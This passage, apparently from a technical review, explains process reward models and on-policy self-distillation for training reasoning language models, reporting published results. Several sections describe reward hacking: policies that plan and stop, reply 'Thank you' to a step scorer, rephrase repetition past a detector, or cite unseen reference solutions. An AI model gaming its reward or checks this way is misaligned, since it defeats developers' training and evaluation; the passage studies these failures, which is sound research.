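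In simulations, every program learned the task from a trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished entering the garden or walking backwards. But the human trainers kept rewarding intermediate steps and showed no sign of cutting those rewards more when a program exploited them. The better a program was at maximizing reward, the harder it was to teach. A weaker program sometimes settled on the right route only because it had not found the loop that gave more reward.

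People who know a learner well may reduce their rewards as it improves. Ho and colleagues tested this with a dog programmed to get better whatever the trainer did. After the dog had walked the route perfectly for seven days, one loop no longer earned a significant net reward, though people still rewarded the intermediate steps. This drop in reward could come too late for a program that finds the loop on the first day.

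Praising people for partial progress usually causes little trouble. A pupil who hears "good" after the first line of a proof takes it as a message about the work, and doesn't repeat the line to get more praise. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people also read punishment as a message, and expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it gets the point across.

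A policy-gradient update includes no step for inferring what the trainer meant. If people mark each step of a solution as correct and an engineer adds up those marks as rewards, the learner is rewarded for writing more correct steps, whether or not the solution needs them. The same can happen with summed scores from learned models. One way to prevent this is to give each action credit only for its own immediate reward, so that the learner has no reason to set up future rewards. But Ho and colleagues point out that this also stops it from learning how its current action affects later ones. They consider it more promising to build learners that treat human feedback as evidence of what the person wants.

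## Step-scoring models that reward the look of good reasoning

People can't mark every step of the millions of solutions that a language model writes during training, so engineers use a process reward model to score the steps. Like the bicycle's bonus, these scores can add up to more than the reward for finishing. They can also be wrong about whether a step is good.

### From labelled steps to a reward

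Engineers first collect solutions, split them into steps, often at blank lines, and label each step. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people judged whether each step was correct. The automatic method samples continuations from each step and uses their success rate as the label, so a step gets 0.75 if six of eight continuations reach the right answer. Singh and colleagues estimated the chance of success the same way.

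*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels measure different things. A person's label records whether the step is correct, while the success rate indicates how promising the position is. A valid step can have a low success rate if it leads to a calculation that the model usually gets wrong, and a slip can have a high one if the continuations usually repair it.

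To build the scorer, engineers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train it as a classifier. For a step with label y (1 for valid, 0 for invalid) and score r, the usual loss is

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

The loss on a valid step is 0.11 if the model scores it 0.9 and 2.30 if the model scores it 0.1. The model can lower this loss by using any feature of the text that helps predict the labels, even one unrelated to logic.

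During reinforcement learning, the trained scorer scores each step of every rollout. A common implementation attaches each score to the last token of its step. Much as in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's credit is then the sum of the scores from that token onward, here minus a baseline computed from other rollouts.

Such scorers are good at choosing between finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The chosen attempts were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt and 57.4% for taking the most common answer. Liu and colleagues find that step scorers often beat whole-solution scorers at this kind of selection, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

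### Why the look of a step earns a score

Suppose half the steps in the labelled data are valid, and the word "therefore" appears in 80% of the valid steps and 20% of the invalid ones. A scorer that used only this word would give 0.8 to steps that contain it and 0.2 to the rest. On this data those scores are perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the steps with "therefore" are valid.

Now a policy trains on the scores and learns to write "therefore" in every step. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of valid steps stays at one half. The word predicted validity only because of how the original solutions were written, and the policy now writes differently. Real scorers use far more than one word, but the same thing can happen with any feature that is easier to produce than a valid step. This also helps explain why a scorer can be useful for selecting among a policy's existing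 solutions but fail in training, which moves the policy towards whatever scores well.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, trace the problem partly to the labels. They argue that annotators, human or automatic, tend to favour certain styles, step lengths and stock phrases, and that the scorer learns these preferences along with validity. In one of their examples, the scorer gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which no number can satisfy.

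Song and colleagues then looked for internal features of two scorers that were unusually active on wrong steps with high scores. For each new step, they averaged the score over the values such a feature could take, so that its actual value no longer affected the result. When the corrected scores guided the search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on easier school problems. The gains are consistent but small, and the correction lowered the scores of the overrated wrong steps by only about 0.04 on average. They also did not train a policy on the corrected scores, which would be a harder test.

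### Adding up the scores

Cheng and colleagues did use their scorer for training. They found that much of the damage came from how training combined the scores, even when the scores were right.

The table shows one of their training examples, a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. Scores here can be negative, and the four steps with negative scores really were wrong. The credits leave out the baseline.

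| Step | Score | Credit, scores summed | Credit, worst steps weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

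When the step scores are summed, the planning steps get large positive credit even though the solution fails, and every step that attempts the calculation gets negative credit. The policy can therefore increase its reward by planning and then stopping, and trained policies did this. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one wrote seven steps with headings, giving advice such as combining the constant terms, but never calculated anything.

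Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding some checks of the final answer did not prevent the collapse.

A video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) failed in a similar way. Late in training, it kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. Reducing the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, a method similar to fading the feedback people get in practice, reduced the problem.

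### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, which they call PURE, values a solution by its lowest score. A proof with one false step is not a proof, however good the other steps are. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight before adding them up:

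weightᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Lower scores get larger weights, and as T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. The last column of the table above uses T = 1, and all nine steps of the failed solution now have negative credit, with the first wrong step having the most.

A smaller example shows which responses each way of combining scores favors. The first response is a four-step solution with a false third step, and its steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The others are sound solutions of two and ten steps, and a reply containing only "Thank you", which the scorer happens to give 0.95. The last column is the sum of the logarithms of the scores, a reward that appears in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

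| Reply | Sum | Average | Minimum | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one false | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 | −2.62 |
| Two sound steps | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.21 |
| Ten sound steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −1.05 |
| "Thank you" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The sum ranks the false solution above the sound two-step one, 2.8 to 1.8, because each extra step that looks good adds to the total. The minimum ranks them correctly, at 0.1 and 0.9. The average does too, but a policy can offset a false step by adding easy ones. With twenty steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the average is still 0.86. A sum of logarithms falls sharply with a false step, but it also falls with every sound step, so it favours short solutions.

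The bottom row is a problem for all of them except the sum, because an empty reply contains no errors.

### What the remedy achieved and what it left

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems, using only checks of the final answer, only step scores, or both. In the runs with both, they checked the answers to just a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, with step scores combined by the minimum:

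| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer checks | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores and some answer checks | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks with roughly 30% as many updates, the speedup that advocates of dense rewards hope for. Combining the two did best on all three models. Its five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks, because nine-tenths of it comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, where the combined method solved nine more. On Qwen2.5-7B, the lead was spread across four of the five benchmarks.

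These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so the row for step scores alone shows the policy before it failed, as it did in every such run. In one run, at about update 270, the step scores shot up while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The scorer reads from left to right and scores each step using only the problem and the steps before it, so its score for "Thank you" can't reflect that the solution ends there. The minimum delayed this failure, but only answer checks, which give an empty reply zero, prevented it in the main runs.

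The baseline caused another failure. One version subtracted the average score per step once for every step, so longer solutions lost more. If a solution's weighted scores add up to 0.9 and the baseline is 0.2, the solution is left with 0.5 if it has two steps and −1.1 if it has ten. The policy learned to stop writing blank lines, which the software used to split solutions into steps. The scorer then received each solution as one enormous step and could no longer judge the reasoning in stages. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

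Answer checks did not prevent every collapse. In one run that combined them with step scores and gave the step scores double weight, the policy began producing long, highly repetitive solutions at update 361. These still ended in the correct answer, so the checker accepted them, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues gave zero reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector, the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed. The step scorer might have caught the repetition if its training data had contained anything like it.

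### Scores that ignore style until training starts

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of published step scorers, Skywork and Qwen, first on edited solutions and then in training. Some edits changed only the style, by rephrasing, lengthening or shortening a solution or by reordering a sentence. Others damaged the logic, for example by inserting a false assumption or pairing the solution with an unrelated question. A good scorer should lower its score only when the logic is damaged.

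The scorers did ignore style. Average scores fell by between 0.01 and 0.04 after edits that kept the meaning, and in the vast majority of cases the change was smaller than 0.1. Damage to the logic lowered average scores by anything from 0.07 to 0.85, depending on the scorer and the type of damage, and many damaged solutions kept high scores. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which scorer is better at detecting an unrelated question, so the comparison between the two is less reliable than the general pattern.)

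Despite this evidence, the training runs suggest that style is still a problem. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics contest, with step scores as the only reward. With a Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

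The Qwen runs already scored each solution by its lowest step score, so they independently reproduce the failure that PURE delayed but could not prevent. The Skywork runs used the last step's score, and the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy had scored 0.246 before training, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). In the earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered a Skywork scorer's scores by only about 0.02. The policy had apparently learned wordings that the scorer favoured and that the earlier test's edits had not covered. A scorer can therefore pass a test on ordinary solutions and still reward style once a policy is optimizing against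 it.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content. But accuracy hardly changed, so most of this share must also come from something other than correct solutions, such as a more elaborate structure that survives rephrasing.

The experiment tested the scorers under unfavorable conditions, because a policy this small can solve almost none of these problems. It had few correct solutions to learn from and little accuracy to lose. The runs show that the reward can rise almost to its maximum without any improvement in mathematics, but they don't show how often this would happen with a stronger policy on easier problems, where PURE's step scores raised accuracy for a while.

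### Why DeepSeek dropped step scorers

DeepSeek had used step scores in *DeepSeekMath* and then abandoned them for its best-known reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these reasons:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning. Mathematics at least has lines of working, but an argument about history has no natural unit.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale.
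- A learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes extra resources.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to check final answers instead. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no neural reward model because DeepSeek feared reward hacking at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the failed attempt as an early experience and says it doesn't prove the approach unworkable. PURE's results support the word "inevitably" for training on step scores alone, but its main runs, which also used a few answer checks, stayed stable.

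Researchers have tried to answer these objections by improving the labels. Liu and colleagues describe methods that accept a label only when sampled continuations and a language model judge agree. Others train one scorer to predict both whether a step is correct and whether it is likely to lead to the answer. OmegaPRM produces labels with less computation by repeatedly halving the range of steps it searches for the first error. In a failed solution of 16 steps, if continuations from step 8 still reach the right answer, the error comes later. This search takes four tests instead of 16. Better labels would reduce the scorer's errors on solutions like those in its training data, but they don't cover the unusual solutions that a policy later produces.

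A more ambitious approach has the scorer write an analysis before giving a score. In all nine comparisons that Liu and colleagues list, scorers that reasoned first beat those that used the same base model but output a number directly. On graduate-level physics questions, accuracy was about 73% with reasoning and 64% without. However, these comparisons only test choosing or searching for solutions, and writing the analysis makes each score take more time and compute.

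Scorers that reason can also learn to exploit the reward they are trained on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded such a scorer for writing critiques that resembled those of people. When the reward counted how many of the human points the critiques covered, the scorer produced far too many critiques. A stricter measure worked at first, but after long training the scorer repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

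The most direct fix is to retrain the scorer as the policy changes. In the earlier example, new labels would show that "therefore" now appears as often in invalid steps as in valid ones, so the word would stop raising a step's score. PRIME, another method that Liu and colleagues describe, updates its scorer during training using the policy's rollouts and their final results. It needs no step labels, but it requires a way to tell which answers are right.

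DeepSeek later combined retraining with a scorer that reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then give the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier rewarded only for matching experts' scores could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reported, so they trained a second model to check whether those flaws existed and justified the score. As rated by the second model, the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

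As the policy improved, its new proofs became training material for the verifier. The labels came from many separate analyses of each proof, which further analyses checked. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts assessed those proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

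This success doesn't show that step rewards work, however. DeepSeek's verifier examines the reasoning in detail, but the policy gets a single score for the whole proof, plus a smaller reward for judging its own proof accurately. With no step scores to add up, a proof can't earn more by containing more steps.

### The comparison with people

The outcome resembles that of a student who corrects the spelling and neglects the argument, but the cause is the scorer's errors rather than limited attention. Training changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, and with an imperfect scorer that direction can lead away from valid reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as strong optimization against a simplified version of what people want, which pushes the policy towards outputs that the scorer's training data hardly covered.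 Giving the policy fewer scores from the same scorer would slow this down without changing its direction. More capacity would help a distracted student but could make this problem worse, because a more capable policy is better at finding the scorer's errors.

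## Token-by-token correction from a teacher that has seen the answer

A step scorer has to learn from labelled examples what a good step looks like, and a policy can exploit the scorer's mistakes. On-policy distillation needs no such labels. A second language model, the teacher, scores each token of the student's solution, and is usually better at the task than the student. In 2026, researchers began testing a version without a second model, in which the student acts as its own teacher with the answer in its prompt.

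### A score for every token

The student first writes a complete rollout. The teacher then processes the same text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The score of the token that the student actually wrote is

score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In the coat problem, suppose the student reaches "30 + 3 =" and writes 34. If the student gave 34 a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is log(0.02/0.40) ≈ −3.0. A token that both models rate at 0.90 scores zero, and one that the teacher rates at 0.40 and the student at 0.10 scores about +1.4. These scores replace the credits in the policy-gradient update. Many versions compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each position, which also shows the student what it should have written.

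In the basic method, each token gets only its own score, so the student isn't rewarded for choosing a token that leads to higher scores later. The average score at a position is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the student and teacher give the same probabilities. If the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 × log 1.8 + 0.5 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.51. The student therefore can't raise its total by adding steps, which policies trained on summed step scores could do. The best it can do is copy the teacher, so the result depends on whether the teacher's behaviour is worth copying.

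### Two ways for a model to teach itself

A stronger teacher is expensive to run, and for the best model no stronger teacher exists. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposes a substitute called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). When a model's program fails, SDPO adds the error message to the model's prompt, along with a successful attempt at the same problem if another rollout produced one. The model then acts as its own teacher, using this longer prompt to score its earlier attempt.

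In one example, the student wrote a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that sentence in its prompt, the model gave a lower probability to the part of the program that set the end of the range, while its probabilities for most of the other tokens changed little.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, proposed a similar method called OPSD, or on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher sees a worked solution from the training data. Both are privileged teachers, because they have information that the student will lack when it works alone. The two groups reported these results:

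| | SDPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher sees | Error messages and successful attempts | A worked solution |
| Main result | 48.8% on coding problems (GRPO: 41.2%) | 43.4% on contest mathematics with a small model (GRPO: 37.7%) |
| Other result | 70.2% on science and tool use (GRPO: 66.6%) | 64.8% on contest mathematics with a larger model (GRPO: 64.0%) |

OPSD also generated far fewer tokens during training, using one rollout of 1,024 tokens per problem while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each. The OPSD and GRPO figures in the table are the best scores each method reached on the test problems at any point in training, so both are somewhat inflated.

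Hübotter and colleagues also tested how much of SDPO's advantage came from scoring individual tokens. They averaged the scores over each rollout so every token got the same credit, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. So part of the gain came from the information in the error messages and successful attempts, and did not require dense credit.

### Practised problems and new ones

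The coding result is limited because it doesn't show whether the model can solve a new problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 problems in their benchmark, using half of each problem's test cases, and then measured accuracy on the same problems with all the test cases, which shows whether a program works on new inputs.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half of the problems set aside. They trained three models with each method, four times each. After 80 updates, roughly where the original comparison ended, the results were as follows:

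| Model | Practised problems, SDPO | Practised problems, GRPO | New problems, SDPO | New problems, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1% | 41.2% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.0% | 41.8% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 48.5% | 36.2% | 25.2% | 32.7% |

The scores on practised problems come from test cases the models had not trained on. With all three models, SDPO was ahead on practised problems and behind on new ones, the same reversal as in the invented figures for class A and class B.

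After 200 updates, GRPO had improved accuracy on new problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, in the order of the table, while SDPO had changed it by −2.5, −0.5 and −9.9 points. SDPO clearly damaged the Olmo model, but it may merely have failed to help Qwen3-14B, since a half-point change is well within the variation between runs. On practised problems, GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 updates for both Qwen models, but SDPO stayed ahead on Olmo.

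SDPO also made solutions less diverse. Adhinarta and colleagues sampled eight programs from Qwen3-14B for each practised problem and found fewer structurally different programs after training with SDPO than with GRPO, which they interpret as a sign of memorization. The teacher's prompt can affect diversity too. When Hübotter and colleagues included the student's own failed attempt in it, the student's choices became more uniform and its accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

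Adhinarta and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five:

| Trained on | Accuracy in that subject, SDPO | Accuracy in that subject, GRPO | Average change in other subjects, SDPO | Average change in other subjects, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
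| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

In four of the five cases, SDPO lowered the model's average accuracy in the other subjects, while GRPO slightly raised it. The exception was training on tool use, but there SDPO left the model slightly worse at tool use itself than before training (57.9%). Some subjects improved even when the average fell. For example, training on physics with SDPO slightly improved biology and chemistry but made tool use much worse.

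The teacher may not have caused all of this damage. SDPO's learning rate in these runs was ten times GRPO's, because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate, and larger updates can make a model forget more. The damage also varied a lot between runs. After training on physics, tool-use accuracy averaged 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. In their own experiments, Hübotter and colleagues found that models trained on coding with SDPO lost slightly less of their general ability than those trained with GRPO. The coding experiment with new problems is therefore better evidence against SDPO than the losses in other subjects.

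### The solution or the thinking mode

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long exploratory passage before answering. With it off, they answer much more directly and do far worse on hard mathematics. In the main OPSD experiments, the student wrote its rollouts with thinking off and the teacher scored them with thinking on. The teacher therefore had two advantages over the student, the solution and the thinking mode.

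Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two separately. They also gave some teachers the solution to a different problem. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics contests for Qwen3-8B:

| Teacher | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking, with the right solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking, with another problem's solution | 65.1% | 33.2% |
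| Thinking, with no solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Not thinking, with the right solution | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Not thinking, with no solution | 64.5% | 20.4% |

The large gains appear only when the teacher thinks and the student is tested without thinking. Replacing the right solution with an irrelevant one made no difference, and removing it helped. But on Qwen3-4B, the thinking teacher did better with a solution than without one (45.8% against 34.4%), and a solution to another problem worked just as well (46.1%). A worked solution in the prompt can apparently change how a teacher scores, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

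The students mostly learned to think with thinking mode off. Their answers became several times longer, and up to 70% of them contained a marker for the end of a thinking passage without one for the start. This is useful for running the model with thinking off, but the model could already reason this way with thinking on.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) independently reached the same conclusion. When the teacher used thinking mode and the students did not, students whose teacher had the solution scored one to two points higher after 20 updates. After 100 updates, students whose teacher lacked it scored higher by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points on models of three sizes, though the 1.4-point lead could be due to chance. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the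 teacher's scores depended on its reasoning mode and the rest of its prompt as well as on the content of the solution. OPSD improved reasoning only under narrow conditions, and the teacher's scores did not predict whether it would.

### A good solver can be a poor marker

The solution did make the teacher much better at solving problems. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3-4B problems that it had failed in all twelve earlier attempts. It solved about 1% of them without the solution and 64% with it. When they cut off a student's work just after a mistake and asked the teacher to continue, the teacher reached a valid solution 66% of the time on its own and 88.5% of the time when given the solution.

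The teacher was much worse at recognizing mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal asked it whether a partial solution was correct so far, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the incorrect ones, even with the full solution in its prompt. A model can recover from a mistake by following the supplied solution without identifying where the student went wrong. On the hard problems, a third of the improved answers closely reproduced that solution.

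Scores computed from a model's token probabilities could still contain information that its verdicts miss. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, tested this by averaging the token scores over each solution and calculating the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. For gpt-oss-20b on the AIME 2025 contest, the AUC was 0.505. When they trained the model with these scores in five ways, accuracy ended between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with only an outcome reward.

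The scores worked better in biology, where the teacher saw the correct answer to each question. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92, and training with SDPO improved accuracy on new questions by about 27%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AUC before using such scores for training. The check takes little compute, but it doesn't test whether gains transfer to other subjects. Adhinarta and colleagues found that training on biology, like training on some other subjects, improved results in that subject but lowered them on average in the others.

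### When the scores would be right

The score measures how the model's prediction changes when its prompt contains the answer. Training requires a measure of how each token changes the student's chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these quantities are different, though they can coincide.

Suppose the student succeeds in half of its attempts at a problem. At one point it writes "wait" in 25% of attempts, namely 40% of those that go on to succeed and 10% of those that fail. After "wait", the chance of success is therefore 0.20/0.25 = 80%. An ideal teacher would use the student's own probabilities among successful attempts and give "wait" 0.40. By Bayes' rule, the score is then

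log(0.40/0.25) = log(0.80/0.50) ≈ +0.47

Each token's score is the log of the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. If the teacher matched the student's own distribution over successful attempts, this score would equal the log of the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it, which is what credit assignment needs. But a teacher with the solution in its prompt may give "wait" a low probability even when the word raises the student's chance of success. If the student gives it a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is log(0.02/0.25) ≈ −2.5, and training discourages the word.

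Adhinarta and colleagues prove a related result for whole solutions. If the teacher is the student with its successful rollouts made more likely, distillation changes the policy in the same direction as the policy gradient. To test whether real privileged teachers meet this condition, they compared each method's first update with the direction that would most increase reward on new problems. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. On coding with Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. In mathematics, it was negative for all 24 versions of OPSD they tried on Qwen models.

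The self-distillation updates were also nearly identical between runs, while GRPO's were very noisy. Low noise is one of the main advantages of dense feedback, but here the updates consistently pointed in an unhelpful direction.

This test covers only small changes to the untrained model. OPSD with a thinking teacher also scored negative, but it greatly improved accuracy with thinking off, so the direction of the first update is not enough to predict the result of a whole training run.

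### How the student loses hesitation

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found the change of sign in real scores. An ordinary teacher gave words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" a positive score on average at points where the student might correct itself, but the average turned negative when the teacher's prompt included the solution. After training, the students used fewer of these words, even relative to the length of their answers.

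They also compared four versions of Qwen3-1.7B, tested with thinking on:

| Training | Average accuracy on three contests |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger teacher, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger teacher, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Itself as teacher, with the solution | 30.8% |

Giving the larger teacher the solution turned a gain of 2.0 points into a loss of 2.2. Kaur and colleagues trained five thinking models by self-distillation on worked mathematics solutions, and the average score of every model fell, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. A teacher given only the final answer did less harm than one given the full solution.

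The damage depended on how long the models could think, so a test with only a short limit would not have shown it. When Kaur and colleagues limited answers to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the trained students did as well as the original models or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models benefited from extra exploration, the students lost their advantage or fell behind.

Zhao and colleagues reported gains, not losses, for the same 1.7B model. One important difference is that their student wrote its training rollouts with thinking off. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its accuracy went from 59.1% to 59.0%, whereas training on thinking rollouts reduced it to 53.2%. If the student doesn't write exploratory passages during training, the teacher can't penalize the hesitation in them.

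Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how a model's writing changes when it is shown the solution. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used ten expressions of uncertainty, including "perhaps" and "check", an average of 182.5 times per response. With the full solution in its prompt, it used them 8.8 times. Shorter responses explain only part of the drop, because the rate also fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than five.

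The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the solution in its prompt. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When they instead used 800 correct responses written without the solution, its accuracy fell only to 51.0%. Every response in both sets had the right answer, so errors in the answers can't explain the difference.

The two sets of responses also differed greatly in length, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing words caused the damage. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which models were trained on their own correct solutions with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Accuracy on the same contest fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another. The contest has only 30 problems, so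 those drops are about two and four problems. Both experiments support the explanation, but neither isolates the effect of these expressions very precisely.

### Learning to act on missing information

The student can copy the teacher's confidence without the knowledge of the answer that justifies it. Suppose two equally common kinds of problem look alike at first, but one requires method A and the other method B. A teacher with the solution goes straight to the right method each time. A student that imitates this learns to choose A half the time and B half the time, without stopping to find out which is right. Trying both and checking would work better, but the teacher never does that, so the student learns to avoid it.

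In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some students justified steps by citing a reference solution they did not have. To prevent this, they changed the teacher's internal activity during scoring to reduce references to the solution and encourage reconsideration. Both behaviours returned to the original model's rates, and accuracy was higher than with standard OPSD.

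Hesitation isn't always useful. Hübotter and colleagues give an example in which a GRPO-trained model answering a chemistry question wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated one calculation four times and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model answered the same question correctly with a response about one-seventh as long. Kim and colleagues found that GRPO could reduce expressions of uncertainty in Qwen3-8B without much change in accuracy on new problems, so some of those expressions were probably unnecessary.

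The harm seems to depend on the variety of problems a model will face. Kim and colleagues suggest that short, confident reasoning works when training covers a narrow range of tasks and the tests resemble those tasks. Broad mathematics tests contain more problems on which the first idea is wrong, so a model needs to notice the mistake and change course. This would explain why SDPO did well on chemistry questions and badly on mathematics.

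### Teachers and corrections that do help

On-policy distillation in general doesn't share the problems of privileged teachers. When Adhinarta and colleagues used Olmo-3-7B-Think, a separately trained thinking model, to teach Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the student's accuracy on contest mathematics rose by 13.8 points, compared with 3.6 points when the student was its own teacher. The student did better when the thinking model taught without seeing the solution (52.2% accuracy) than when it had seen it (50.4%). The thinking model's advantage came from skills it could use when given the same prompt as the student, including how to search for an answer.

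A privileged solution can still help if the method removes some of its side effects. Purified OPSD compares the usual teacher with one that sees the solution but not the problem. The second teacher's preferences probably come from the solution's wording, so the method discounts them. Qiu and Agarwal trained thinking students of three sizes with both versions. After 100 updates, students trained with the purified version scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while those trained with the standard version scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. The gain is good evidence that a solution can provide useful supervision, because a teacher without it would have been identical to the initial student and taught it nothing.

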